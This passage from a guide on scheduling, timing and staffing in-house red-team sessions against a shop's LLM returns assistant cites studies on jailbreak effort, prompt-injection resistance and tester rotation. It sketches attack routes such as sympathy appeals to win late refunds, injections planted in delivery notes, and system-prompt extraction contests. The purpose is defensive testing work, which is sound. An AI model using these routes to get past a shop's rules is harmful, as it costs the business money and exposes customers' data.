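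A stronger reason not to hold sessions too often is that the team needs time to fix what they find. Suppose each weekly session produces two findings and the defenders have time to fix one. After twelve weeks, twelve known attacks will still work on the live assistant. Finding weaknesses faster than the team can fix them doesn't help customers. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises leaving enough time in the schedule for countermeasures, and NIST suggests measuring how quickly an organisation carries out the recommendations from its security checks. A team could do both by counting the open findings at the start of each session.

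Infrequent scheduled sessions also do well in this calculation if the team tests important changes before release. Suppose the shop holds a one-hour session every four weeks and adds a four-hour session before each important change. The long session catches 76 per cent of the weaknesses that the change would introduce, so those never reach a customer. The other 24 per cent stay open for 11.3 weeks on average, until a scheduled session catches them. The average time open across all weaknesses introduced by changes is therefore 0.24 × 11.3, or 2.7 weeks. That is slightly better than weekly one-hour sessions with no extra testing, and with four important changes a year it takes 29 hours of sessions instead of 52.

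But this result holds only for changes the team knows about. If the provider changes the model without notice, a new weakness still stays open for 11.3 weeks on the monthly calendar and 2.8 on the weekly one. Cancelling a monthly session also leaves an eight-week gap, compared with two weeks for a weekly session. A monthly calendar therefore suits a stable application with a pinned model and strict control over releases, and it needs somebody to reschedule cancelled sessions.

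### Choosing an interval for the returns assistant

The team should first make sure that no important change goes live without a session, since this protects customers at the moment of greatest risk. It can then set the calendar by deciding how long, on average, it is willing to leave an undiscovered weakness open. If that limit is M weeks, the formula gives the longest acceptable interval between sessions on the same harm:

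T = M / (1/p − 1/2).

Suppose the product manager of the invented shop accepts a mean of nine weeks to find a flaw that causes either of the top two harms, a late refund or the disclosure of another customer's order. With p = 0.3, each of these harms needs a session every 3.2 weeks, or roughly every three. A weekly hour is enough. The first week covers late refunds, the second covers other customers' orders, and the third covers one of the three remaining harms, so each of those three gets a session every nine weeks. Their mean is about 25 weeks, which is tolerable for a misquoted policy and for a refund to the wrong card, which scored low on ease.

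The detection chance is the weakest part of this calculation because the team has to guess it at first. If the true figure is 0.15, the same calendar leaves the top two harms open for 18.5 weeks instead of 8.5. The product manager should revisit the interval once the team's log supports a better estimate. The priorities will shift too. Once the developer makes the refund tool check the purchase date itself, late refunds can move to the slower group, which frees some sessions for testing the disclosure of orders.

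If twelve weeks pass without a new finding or an important change, the shop could move to one session every two weeks. The team will have attacked each of the top two harms four times in those twelve weeks, but a weakness with a detection chance of 0.3 still has a 24 per cent chance of going undetected in all four sessions, so stopping altogether would be rash. Holding sessions every two weeks doubles the mean time a weakness stays open, to 17 weeks for the top two harms, and the product manager has to accept that openly. The team returns to weekly sessions after a serious new finding or a change of model.

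The team should suspend this schedule when repairs fall behind. If the number of open findings has risen at three sessions in a row, the team should spend the next scheduled hour on fixes and keep doing so until the number falls. It should still hold sessions before a release, because postponing those would only add to the backlog of weaknesses.

A growing backlog of findings is the clearest sign that sessions are too frequent. Repeat findings and falling attendance are other signs. Several sessions in a row that find nothing are harder to interpret, because the assistant may be sound or the attackers may have run out of ideas. The team should try a new attacker or attack route before holding sessions less often.

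Sessions are too infrequent if customers report weaknesses before the team finds them. The same is true if developers can use the version history to trace most findings to changes made months earlier, because those weaknesses were open all that time. It is also a bad sign if a change went live without a session because the next scheduled one seemed close enough.

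## How long a session should last and how to use the time

An hour-long session leaves the attacker about 35 minutes to attack, because the briefing, written findings and discussion take up the rest. That is usually enough to test one of the application's own rules, such as the returns assistant's 30-day limit. It is far too short to test the strongest safeguards a large provider builds into its model, which can take a specialist most of a working day. No research on LLMs seems to compare session lengths directly, so part of the case for an hour comes from ordinary software testing.

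### Sessions in software testing

Exploratory testers work without a script and decide what to try next as they go. This finds bugs quickly but makes it hard for a manager to know what anyone has tested. Bach (2000), in *Session-Based Test Management*, describes how he and his brother James solved this problem for a demanding client, which James identifies in *SBTM* as Hewlett-Packard. They made the session the basic unit of work and defined it as "an uninterrupted block of reviewable, chartered test effort". The tester has a mission, ignores email, meetings and phone calls, and leaves a report that someone else can examine.

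A normal session lasted about 90 minutes, a short one 45 minutes and a long one two hours. Afterwards the tester and the test manager held a debriefing about what had happened, what the tester had achieved, what had got in the way, what remained to do and how the tester felt about it. When the team tried skipping debriefings, the reports got worse and the statistics drawn from them became meaningless. This is one team's experience, and Bach admitted the method was still fairly new to him.

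Bach expected each tester to complete about three sessions a day, but over two months the average was about two, and testers spent only about a third of their time testing. He had them estimate how much of each session they spent looking for problems, investigating them and setting up. The invented team could do the same, because losing ten minutes to a broken test copy would take up more than a quarter of its attack time.

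The charter, protected time, written report and debriefing also apply to attacks on prompts. Bach counted report writing as part of the session but debriefing as separate work, so by his measure the invented shop's hour contains one short session, with 35 minutes of attacking and 10 of writing. His testers worked full time and could start another session the same afternoon, but the six colleagues normally wait a week for their next one. They also need to spend some of their time repeating attacks, because the model's answers vary.

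### One long attempt or several short ones

*More Testers* (Mäntylä and Itkonen, 2012) examined whether one person working alone finds more defects than several people who split the same number of hours. The participants were students on a software-testing course at Aalto University in Finland. In the first year, 79 students had two hours to test a set of features in jEdit, a text editor. In the second year, 51 students tested the same features with no time limit, and took 9.87 hours on average. The researchers had planted 24 defects in those features, and the students also found real ones.

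The students worked alone. To estimate what a group would have found, Mäntylä and Itkonen put the students in 10,000 random orders and counted how many new defects each additional student found.

| Testers | Total hours | Different defects found (average) |
|---|---|---|
| One, no time limit | 9.87 | 11.28 |
| One, limited to two hours | 2 | 7.58 |
| Two, limited to two hours each | 4 | 12.07 |
| Three, limited to two hours each | 6 | 15.11 |
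| Five, limited to two hours each | 10 | 19.32 |

Five hurried testers found 71 per cent more defects than one unhurried tester in almost the same total time. The first two rows help explain why. A single tester found fewer than four extra defects in nearly eight extra hours, while a second tester added more than that in two hours. People notice different things, and one person soon runs out of new defects to find.

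The two groups came from different years, and the unhurried students reported their own hours. More of the unhurried students had professional testing experience (43 per cent, compared with 21), any effect of which should have favoured them. Larger groups also produced a higher share of invalid findings, from about 18 per cent for a single hurried tester to 31 per cent for five together, excluding duplicates.

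An earlier study of document reviews by Biffl and Halling, which Mäntylä and Itkonen cite, found almost no difference between one reader and several readers with the same total time. One reader found 18 per cent of the defects in four hours, and two readers with two hours each found 16 per cent. With six hours in total, three readers did slightly better than one. Those readers had no real deadline, and Mäntylä and Itkonen suspect that time pressure would have changed the result. They may be right, but their own experiment can't settle it because it didn't include a group that shared the work without a time limit.

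Neither study involved an LLM, and the student experiment tested nothing shorter than two hours. A text editor's defects are also present every time someone tests it, whereas a jailbreak may take a long conversation and some luck. Still, if a charter warrants two hours of testing, two people working separately for an hour each is probably better than one person working for two.

### What people managed in 45 minutes

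*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a small company's situation, because the attackers were not AI specialists. They were 20 students and graduates of regional South Korean universities, whom many employers and others in the country regard as inferior to graduates of universities in Seoul. After a 20-minute introduction, each participant had 45 minutes to get a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to produce that stereotype. They could use prepared templates and documented each attempt as they went.

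The 20 participants made 82 attempts, of which 52 succeeded, 14 were ambiguous and 16 failed. An attempt averaged 6.7 exchanges with the chatbot, and the longest took 26. Most participants got stuck at first, then improved quickly after their first success. They rated their effort at 8.4 out of 10 and the mental demand at 7, and 14 of them said that 45 minutes was too short.

Each participant made 4.1 attempts on average, or one every 11 minutes including documentation. At that pace, 35 minutes is enough for three serious attempts, and an attacker who plans to cover ten ideas will probably test none of them properly. The success rate of 63 per cent is less useful. It is weak evidence about other applications, since getting a chatbot to voice a prejudice in a role-play is a different task from getting a tool to issue a refund.

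The complaints about too little time are limited evidence that sessions should be longer. Kim and colleagues gave everyone the same 45 minutes, so they could not tell whether a longer session would have produced more. People who have just learned how to break something also naturally want to carry on, which may explain some of the complaints.

A time limit can also change what people attack. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six red-teaming exercises on models such as GPT-4 and Claude. Crowd workers and visitors to a live event had a time limit per person or per task, while subject experts mostly worked without one. Some of the testers with a limit kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and left harder ones untested. The experts explored different risks in more detail.

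The experts also knew more, and some had a version of the model without its safety guardrails, so the time limit may explain only part of the difference. No one can separate these causes using the public reports that Feffer and colleagues relied on. But a team can, with little effort, keep attackers from switching to an easier harm under time pressure by naming one harm in the charter.

### When an hour is too short

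Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published how long its experts took to break models' safeguards by finding a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads the institute's red team, contrasts a single toxic reply with a universal jailbreak, a recipe that consistently produces harmful, accurate information over the many exchanges that a harmful project would require.

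The times vary enormously, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025:

| What the experts attacked | Expert time |
|---|---|
| One model's safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| The same safeguards on another model, released six months later | More than 7 hours |
| One model's safeguards against a non-biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| The same model's safeguards against biological misuse | 5 hours |
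| A model whose weights anyone can download | 20 minutes |

The institute's experts later needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives about the same figure and mentions that the team can send a model thousands of automated prompts, so the hours don't represent manual prompting alone. Jailbreaks may take longer now. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's new flagship as significantly harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, but doesn't say how many more hours experts need.

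If an expert needs seven hours to break a safeguard, a 35-minute attack by a customer service colleague that finds nothing is no evidence that the safeguard is sound. At 35 minutes of attack per one-hour session, the team would need twelve sessions to reach seven hours, and its attackers would be less skilled than the expert. The team should leave testing such safeguards to the provider and specialists.

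An hour should be enough to find the more obvious ways around the returns assistant's 30-day rule, though nobody has measured this for rules that companies write themselves. The institute found that a safeguard's strength depends mostly on how much effort developers put into it, and the invented shop wrote only one sentence. Getting a single late refund is also much easier than finding a universal jailbreak.

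Testing for prompt injection may take more attempts than a person can make. In OpenAI's automated tests, the share of hidden instructions that the model resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. If an attacker sends 30 such injections in a session and each has the same independent chance of success, at least one gets through in 68 per cent of sessions at the lower resistance rate and 6 per cent at the higher. At the higher rate, an even chance of at least one success would take about 330 injections, or eleven sessions. A person who learns from each reply can do better than this, and OpenAI's attacks were not designed for any particular shop. But if dozens of attempts on a new model have failed, the team should let a script send the variations and keep the session for new ideas.

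### A plan for 60 minutes

Here is one way to spend the hour on the invented shop's first charter, the late refund. The recorder has already checked that the test copy is isolated.

| Minutes | Activity (invented example) |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Briefing. The recorder reads out the charter, and the attacker says which approach comes first. |
| 5–15 | First approach: appeals to sympathy. |
| 15–25 | Second approach: a dispute about the date from which the 30 days run. |
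| 25–35 | Third approach, or more time on the second if it is getting somewhere. |
| 35–40 | The attacker repeats the most promising attempt in new chats and starts nothing new. |
| 40–50 | Writing up. The attacker writes down the steps, and the recorder follows them in a new chat to see whether they work. |
| 50–60 | Debrief. The three people go through Bach's five points, then agree who will make the repair and what the next charter should say. |

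The three ten-minute blocks match the pace of the Korean participants. The five minutes of repetition are needed because the model's answers vary. The write-up gets ten minutes, while everyone still remembers the details. If the attacker succeeds three times, the recorder should stop the attack early to leave more than ten minutes for the write-up, since one finding that a colleague can reproduce is worth more than three that nobody can.

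The attacker will often want to continue after minute 40. The recorder should refuse, because the extra time would come out of the write-up or the debrief, and Bach's team had problems with reports that had no debrief. If a session starts late, the team should shorten the attack.

### Dead ends and promising approaches

Bach's rule was that a tester who was making no progress should abandon the session and start another. The shop has only one session a week, so the attacker should abandon the approach instead. At minutes 15 and 25, the recorder asks whether the replies are any closer to what the charter defines as success. If the assistant has given the same refusal to every appeal to sympathy, the attacker tries a different approach. If it has started to recalculate the return period from a different date, the attacker continues for another ten minutes.

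The ten-minute limit is a rule of thumb, and it will sometimes end an attack that was about to work. To reduce that risk, the attacker marks the best failed attempt, and after the session a developer runs a script that sends it to the test copy 50 times. If the attempt works one time in twenty, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one of the 50 tries will succeed.

An attacker may also come across a weakness outside the charter. Bach let testers follow such discoveries if they looked important, and the manager rewrote the charter afterwards to match what they had done. That suited a team with several sessions a day. In a 35-minute attack, the session will drift towards whatever is easiest to break if the attacker follows these discoveries. It is better to note the weakness for a later charter and return to the target, unless it is so serious that somebody has to tell the product manager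 immediately.

When time runs out on a promising approach, the recorder saves the whole chat and the attacker writes one sentence on what to try next. The next session starts there, under the same charter. Bach did much the same with charters that were too large for one session, by narrowing them or scheduling more sessions. In the invented shop, suppose the assistant agrees at minute 38 that the 30 days start from delivery, but hasn't yet requested the refund. That is close enough to a real loss for the three colleagues to meet again within a day or two.

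An approach that has filled two further sessions without a finding should go back on the ranked list of harms and be prioritised against everything else. Otherwise an attacker can spend a month on a favourite idea while four other harms go untested.

### When to take 90 minutes

A longer session loses a smaller share of its time to talking and writing:

| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Briefing |
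| 5–35 | Attack |
| 35–40 | Break, away from the screen |
| 40–70 | Attack |
| 70–80 | Writing up |
| 80–90 | Debrief |

This makes the session 50 per cent longer but increases attack time by 71 per cent, from 35 minutes to 60. The second half may be less productive, since the Korean participants found even 45 minutes hard work. The break helps with tiredness and gives the attacker a natural point to drop an approach.

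The extra half-hour suits targets that need preparation. For example, an attacker working through delivery notes has to plant a note in a dummy order and then try it in two separate chats. The extra time may also help first-time attackers, who tend to spend the first part of a session getting started, but a 20-minute introduction on another day would solve that problem in less time.

The shop should keep an ordinary test of one rule to an hour. Each staff member has only an hour a week, so a 90-minute session leaves everyone who attends with half an hour less for the next one. A team that always needs 90 minutes is probably writing its charters too broadly.

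### Limits on exposure to disturbing material

Asking an assistant for late refunds is unlikely to upset anyone. But the invented team may later add toxic output to its list of harms, and then someone will have to spend the session getting the assistant to produce abuse and reading it, which could upset them.

Kim and colleagues found that participants' distress rose sharply over the 45 minutes (an effect size of 1.08, where 0.8 is usually considered large), and so did their negative feelings. Their self-esteem as individuals stayed about the same, but their sense of how others valued their group fell. Five of the 20 reacted strongly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One described a pounding heartbeat, and others felt hurt, ashamed or drained.

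These people were provoking insults against their own group, which is probably worse than reading general abuse. The study had no comparison group, and it gave participants more protection than most companies would. The researchers screened out seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, watched for distress throughout, and offered a guided breathing exercise, a debriefing and details of free counselling. Some participants valued the work and felt they were protecting others like themselves. Kim and colleagues note that research on the psychological effects of red teaming is scarce, and their study doesn't establish a safe number of minutes.

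A cautious team can still set some rules for sessions that may involve disturbing material. The charter should warn people in advance, and anyone may decline or leave without giving a reason. Managers shouldn't copy the researchers' screening, because employers shouldn't question staff about trauma and the right to refuse serves the same purpose. The attack should last no more than 35 minutes, because 45 minutes distressed people who had been warned. Participants should take a break of at least five minutes before the write-up, even if the session then runs over the hour. Nobody should do this kind of session two weeks in a row.

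People who belong to a targeted group often recognise subtle insults that others miss, and in the Korean study, participants who were more sensitive to bias also had more successful attacks. But the material is also most likely to hurt people from the targeted group. They may volunteer as attackers, but nobody should ask them to because of who they are.

The defender and the recorder see the same replies as the attacker, so the rules have to cover all three. In the debrief, Bach's last point, how the tester feels, needs a proper answer. If someone is still upset the next day, the product manager should offer them support and take them off the topic.

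### Signs of a wrong time budget

The recorder should note the minute at which each attack first worked so that the team can judge the length of its sessions. If most findings come in the last ten minutes of attacking, the sessions are probably too short, because the recorder is stopping the attackers just as they become productive. The team can try narrower charters first, then a 90-minute session.

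The team can't conclude much from one late finding, because 29 per cent of findings would fall in the last ten minutes even if they were spread evenly over the 35. Six findings are more informative, since four or more of them would fall in the last ten minutes by chance only about 6 per cent of the time. The team should also check that the attacker wasn't saving the best idea for last.

If no session produces anything after the first ten minutes, the remaining 25 may be wasted. The log should show why. If the attacker kept trying different things and failed, the length was reasonable, because the attacker learned something about the assistant. If the attacker kept rewording the same request, the session needed a better list of ideas or a different attacker. If the attacker produced the charter's harm so easily that there was nothing left to do, the team should fix the weakness and attack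 something harder, since a shorter session would only hide the problem.

Ten minutes may also be too short for the write-up. If colleagues regularly can't reproduce what the attacker reported, or the attacker finishes the notes from memory the next morning, the team should move five minutes from the attack to the write-up.

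## Rotating who attacks and who defends

Teams that rotate roles hope to find weaknesses that fixed roles would miss. A new attacker may try attacks the last one didn't think of, and someone who has defended a prompt may have learned where prompts break. The evidence that new attackers help is fairly strong and comes mostly from usability testing. The evidence that defending makes people better attackers comes from two contests and is weaker, because skilled people may be good at both. Nobody seems to have compared a rotating team with a fixed one on the same LLM application.

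### Different people find different problems

In usability testing, evaluators watch people use a product and list the problems those people run into. For *The evaluator effect in usability studies* (1998), Jacobsen, Hertzum and John gave four evaluators the same four videotaped sessions to analyse separately. Together they listed 93 problems. Only 20 per cent appeared on all four lists, and 46 per cent appeared on just one.

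Experience doesn't remove the effect. *The evaluator effect* (2003), a review of eleven studies, found it among both novice and experienced evaluators, and for both severe and cosmetic problems. Average agreement between two evaluators ranged from 5 to 65 per cent. In *What you get is what you see* (2014), Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen had 19 experienced professionals, split into two groups, analyse recorded sessions. On average, each professional reported about a third of the problems their group reported. For problems that at least one member considered serious or critical, the share was 50 per cent in one group and 40 per cent in the other.

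Agreement here is the number of problems both evaluators found, divided by the number that either found. Sauro, in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, collected 33 such figures and got a median of 27 per cent. If two evaluators find ten problems each and agree at that rate, they find almost 16 different problems between them, so the second adds 57 per cent to the first one's list. When evaluators watched the same participants, median agreement rose to 59 per cent, and at that rate the second would add only 26 per cent. Two attackers probably agree at closer to the lower rate, because they choose what they type and therefore see different replies.

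Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a problem, though. *The evaluator effect* attributes the disagreement partly to vague criteria, which let evaluators accept anything as a problem. Attackers should agree more than usability evaluators do if a charter defines success and a colleague has to reproduce each finding.

These studies also don't show what the same evaluator would have found on a second look, which is the baseline for judging whether rotation helps. The text-editor experiment described earlier comes closer, because adding a second tester there helped more than giving the first one extra time. Changing the attacker will therefore probably help, though nobody has measured by how much for prompts.

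Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* advises teams that test in several rounds to decide whether to move attackers to different harms each round, in order to get different perspectives on each harm and keep people creative. It gives no data to support this advice and doesn't mention swapping attackers with defenders. Automated attackers can become repetitive too. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), a measure of the variety of their attacks fell by 37 to 39 per cent over twelve rounds.

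Microsoft also warns that people need time to become familiar with a new harm. A 35-minute attack is too short for that, so attackers in the invented shop should read the charter and the earlier findings on that harm the day before.

### Whether defending makes a better attacker

The largest body of evidence on this comes from secure programming. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2020) reports on three contests with 156 teams, held in 2015 and 2016. Teams had about two weeks to build a program to a specification, such as software connecting a bank to its cash machines. They then spent about two weeks attacking one another's programs, with access to the source code. In a final phase, the builders could repair their own programs. Most participants came from an online cybersecurity course.

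Of the 141 teams that attacked, 115 had also built a program that passed the organisers' tests. After adjusting for team size and differences between the contests, these teams found about four more security bugs each than the other 26, though the estimate is imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 7.92). Each additional team member was associated with about 1.2 more bugs, so the gap was equivalent to slightly more than three extra people. Successful builders also had higher overall attack scores, which included ordinary bugs, but that difference was not statistically significant.

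Parker and colleagues think, plausibly, that building a program gives insight into how similar ones fail. They also point out that programming ability may explain part of the result. Of the other 26 teams, 18 had tried to build a program and not qualified, so the comparison is largely between teams that could write a working program in two weeks and teams that couldn't. Nobody randomly assigned teams to build or not to build.

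Closer evidence comes from a contest described in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024). Teams first protected a secret in a system prompt, using further instructions and filters on the model's replies. In the next phase, teams tried to extract the secrets from other teams' defences. The organisers accepted 44 defences that still let the model answer ordinary requests, and attackers broke each one at least once.

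Two of the three winning attack teams had also written winning defences. If the three attack winners had been picked at random from the 65 teams that attacked, such an overlap would have happened less than once in 200 draws. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but skill could explain the overlap as well as experience of defending could. Having written a defence did help attackers guess what was behind a refusal. They often assumed, correctly, that other teams had built defences like their own, and teams that designed attacks around such assumptions often got the secret.

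In both contests, teams attacked programs or prompts that other people had written. The invented shop has only one prompt, and after a few weeks all six colleagues will know it well.

### When attackers know the defences too well

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 practitioners in China, including red teamers at technology companies, outsourced testers and university researchers. More than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience. The interviews can show that a problem occurs, but not how common it is.

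One researcher said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model look for faults in that training, become less creative and fall into the defenders' traps. This seems to contradict the contests, in which builders did better. The likely explanation is that experience with a type of system helps attackers, while detailed knowledge of one system's safeguards tempts them to test only those. In the invented shop, a developer who has just written a filter for refund requests will try to get a request past it. A stranger might put the request in a delivery note, which the filter doesn't check.

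That explanation is a guess based on one interview and two contests, but as a precaution, people should take turns attacking and defending, and never attack their own work. Ren and colleagues suggest involving people from outside the organisation to bring in new ideas.

Several interviewees both attacked and defended. One researched threats, simulated attacks and wrote up improvements for other departments. Another worked in a team that divided up the day's attacks and afterwards identified where and how to fix the problems. Combining the roles like this requires fewer people, but it isn't rotation. One person could find a weakness, fix it and declare it closed without anyone else checking it.

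### Rank, pressure and unpleasant work

Some of the problems interviewees described had little to do with what attackers knew. An outsourced tester recalled his boss hinting, on the fifth day of a test, that the attackers should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team got into the back end of a weather forecasting system and paused its sensors. The leadership was furious and ordered the team to stop.

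Red teaming at these organisations often took place after the software was finished, when a serious finding could delay the release. Frequent sessions should make findings less disruptive, because less finished work is at risk each time. Rotation helps too, since this week's defender will soon be an attacker and has less reason to treat findings as a defeat. But rotation can't protect a team from a manager who wants a clean result. In the invented shop's charter, the product manager, who also has release dates to meet, decides whether a halted session resumes. The recorder should therefore log who stopped a session and why. In weeks when the product manager attacks or defends, the charter should name someone else to make that decision.

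Rank can also decide the outcome. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and elsewhere the entire red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern who tells a senior engineer that a safeguard doesn't work may have trouble being heard. Rotation is one way to avoid leaving the attacking permanently to the most junior people, but it works only if senior people take turns attacking and junior people sometimes defend. Rotating interns between types of harm doesn't correct the imbalance if the senior engineers always defend.

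The most unpleasant work also went to people with little standing. One woman in the study said that men at her company who were uncomfortable testing for AI-generated pornography moved to other tasks or left. Managers considered women less likely to quit and gradually gave them the work.

Rotation would share this burden, but it would also expose more people to the material. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) compares red teamers with content moderators, whose repeated exposure to distressing material can harm their mental health, and adds that red teamers also have to help create it. There is little research on the psychological effects, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) also points out, so nobody knows whether it is better for one person to attend six such sessions or for six people to attend one each. It is safer to rotate sessions on disturbing harms only among volunteers,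 within the exposure limits set out earlier. The product manager should keep count of who volunteers, because if the same two junior colleagues always do, they may feel unable to refuse.

### A weakness that only one person would find

Suppose three people at the invented shop could attack, but only one of them would ever think of a certain trick. Nobody knows in advance who that person is, and they have a 0.5 chance of making the trick work in any session where they attack.

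If the three take turns in a random order, the right person gets their first turn in session 1, 2 or 3, which is session 2 on average. With a 0.5 chance of succeeding on each turn, they miss once on average before they succeed, and each miss adds three sessions. It therefore takes five sessions on average (2 + 3) for them to succeed.

If the team instead picks one permanent attacker at random, it has a one-in-three chance of picking the person who can find the weakness, and that person needs two sessions on average. If it picks anyone else, it never finds the weakness.

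| Sessions held (invented example) | Chance of having found it, three people in turn | Chance of having found it, one permanent attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 3 | 50% | 29% |
| 6 | 75% | 33% |
| 12 | 94% | 33% |

Rotation is never worse in this example, and its advantage grows over time. Planning to rotate greatly benefits a team that runs regular sessions, but not one that holds a single session before launch.

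The example assumes that nobody knows who the right person is. If the team does know, that person should attack, because they would find the weakness in two sessions on average instead of five.

### The loss of specialist skill

A team often has some idea of who is good at attacking, and the differences can be large. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues had 324 crowd workers try to make AI assistants say harmful things. About 50 of these workers made roughly 80 per cent of the 38,961 attacks. The number of attacks doesn't measure skill, so Ganguli and colleagues also estimated how effective each worker was. Some were particularly effective and others were not.

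The models of 2022 are a poor guide to current ones, but attackers still vary widely in skill. In the contest on system prompts, 30 of the 65 attacking teams extracted no secrets. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes human attackers in open competitions as ranging from highly skilled to largely inexperienced. Six colleagues who look after the same assistant probably vary less than these competitors, but a developer who follows security news and a customer service colleague who has never tried a jailbreak may still differ greatly in skill.

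Rotation can delay the discovery of a different kind of weakness, one that a specialist is much more likely to find. Suppose the specialist has a 0.5 chance of finding it in a session, and each of two colleagues has a 0.1 chance. If the specialist always attacks, finding it takes two sessions on average. If the three take turns, it takes almost four, so the weakness stays open nearly twice as long. If either colleague attacked alone every week, it would take ten sessions on average.

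The harm being tested determines which of the two examples is more realistic. To get a late refund, an attacker needs to know how customers argue, and anyone in the shop might think of a new excuse. Hiding an injection in a delivery note requires understanding how the application assembles its prompt, and two of the six may be much better at that than the rest.

Skill also grows with practice. Parker and colleagues found no clear benefit from the online cybersecurity course, and suspect that people learn to find security flaws mainly by discovering them or seeing specific examples. If that is right, a novice's turn as attacker is partly training, and a team whose specialist always attacks will have nobody trained to replace them when they leave.

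### A six-week rota

The invented shop's sessions have had one attacker so far. The rota below adds a second, because two people tend to find more problems than one person with twice the time. The two attackers work on the same charter in separate chats and don't compare notes until the write-up. Working separately also lets the team use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many problems both missed.

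A, B and C are the developers, D is the product manager, and E and F work in customer service.

| Week (invented example) | Harm | Attackers | Defender | Recorder | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late refund | C, E | A | B | D, F |
| 2 | Another customer's order | D, F | B | E | A, C |
| 3 | Refund to the wrong card | A, C | E | F | B, D |
| 4 | Late refund | B, D | F | C | A, E |
| 5 | Another customer's order | A, E | C | D | B, F |
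| 6 | Wrong statement of the policy | B, F | D | A | C, E |

Over six weeks, each person attacks twice, defends once, records once and has two weeks free. The harms follow the earlier calendar, so week 9 covers disclosure of the system prompt.

In weeks 1 to 5, each recorder defends the following week, after watching a whole session closely. This gives them some of the preparation time that Microsoft recommends. Each defender is then free for a week and can use the hour for repairs.

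Customer service colleagues can rewrite a sentence of the system prompt, but they may not be able to change the refund tool. When E, F or D defends, one of the developers is free that week and can write the code, but the defender still decides what the repair has to achieve.

Nobody in this cycle tries to trigger the same harm they defend against. For example, A defends against late refunds in week 1 and tries to trigger other harms in weeks 3 and 5. When late refunds come up again in week 4, B and D attack whatever A repaired.

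After six weeks, everyone moves two letters along, so A takes C's place, B takes D's, and E and F take A's and B's. Each person then defends against a different harm. E defends in week 7 without having recorded the week 6 session, but is free that week and can use the hour to read the log. By the end of week 12, all six have attacked late refunds at least once, unless the rules below force a swap.

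Rotation affects the chance of finding hidden weaknesses much as it did in the example with three people. Suppose only one of the six could find a particular way to get a late refund, again with a 50 per cent chance each time they attack. The team would have a 58 per cent chance of finding it within twelve weeks under the rota, compared with 31 per cent if two people chosen at random were the permanent attackers.

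### Rules for the rota

Nobody should attack a prompt or a repair that they wrote, because they know what the text is supposed to mean and find it hard to read any other way. The rule applies to the target named in the charter. If A wrote the purchase-date check in the refund tool, A stays out of sessions on that check but may still attack refunds through delivery notes. When the rota assigns an author to attack their own work, they swap with one of the two people who are free that week. If one person wrote the entire prompt, that person should defend or record until somebody else has rewritten the part under attack.

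An author who attends as defender can help by naming the parts of the prompt they trust least, but should wait until both attackers have chosen and tried their first approach. Otherwise everyone starts from the author's view of the prompt.

Findings stay with their defender until the repair is finished, even if that takes longer than the free week. Otherwise each new defender inherits other people's unfinished repairs and has little reason to complete them. The programming contests suggest how easily repairs can be left undone. Builders could win back points by repairing their programs, but their repairs covered only 23, 38 and 45 per cent of the accepted bug reports in the three contests. The organisers offered prizes to more teams in the third contest, but participation in repairs still didn't seem to rise. The lesson about naming an owner probably applies to a shop too, but the percentages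 won't, because many of those builders had little left to gain, whereas a shop can lose money if it leaves a known weakness open.

An outsider should take one attacker's place once every six weeks. This could be someone from accounts or the warehouse, as long as they have never worked on the assistant. Microsoft recommends including ordinary users who were not involved in development, because they notice harms that regular users might meet. One company in the interview study recruits aggressive users for its tests and places them among its professional red teamers. The outsider needs a short introduction and should use the same test copy as everyone else. The attacker they replace has the hour free, and this should be a different person each cycle.

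Outsiders should not read the log before they attack. Microsoft suggests that red teamers look at one another's examples in a shared file to get ideas and avoid duplicates. That is good advice for the six colleagues, who need to know what the team has already tried, but it would remove the main reason for inviting an outsider. If an outsider wastes ten minutes on an old attack, the team at least learns that a newcomer thinks of it early.

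Colleagues also need to be careful about skipping old attacks. A manager in one of the interviews told red teamers to skip any strategy already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed it. Attackers should skip an old attack only if the regression tests replay it.

Specialists stay on as attackers for the hardest harms. Microsoft also recommends assigning experts to the harms they know, such as having security specialists probe for jailbreaks and disclosure of the system prompt. In the invented shop, the developer who knows most about injections is an attacker in every session on delivery notes, and the second attacker rotates. The specialist can find flaws that others might miss, and the second attacker learns how to find them. If the specialist made the last repair on that route, the rule about authors takes priority and the next best person attacks instead.

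Results from a few sessions are weak evidence of anyone's skill, so they are a poor basis for choosing the specialist. Suppose the log contains six findings after the first cycle, and one of the six participants made three of them. Even if all six were equally good, there would be a 37 per cent chance that one of them would have three or more. Training and experience are a better basis for the choice until the log is much longer.

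Managers also should not reward people for the number of their findings. Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their crowd workers per set of conversations, and some workers reused the same template to produce attacks quickly. A colleague who wants the highest count will do much the same, and will avoid harms that are hard to elicit.

### Full rotation, partial rotation or a standing red team

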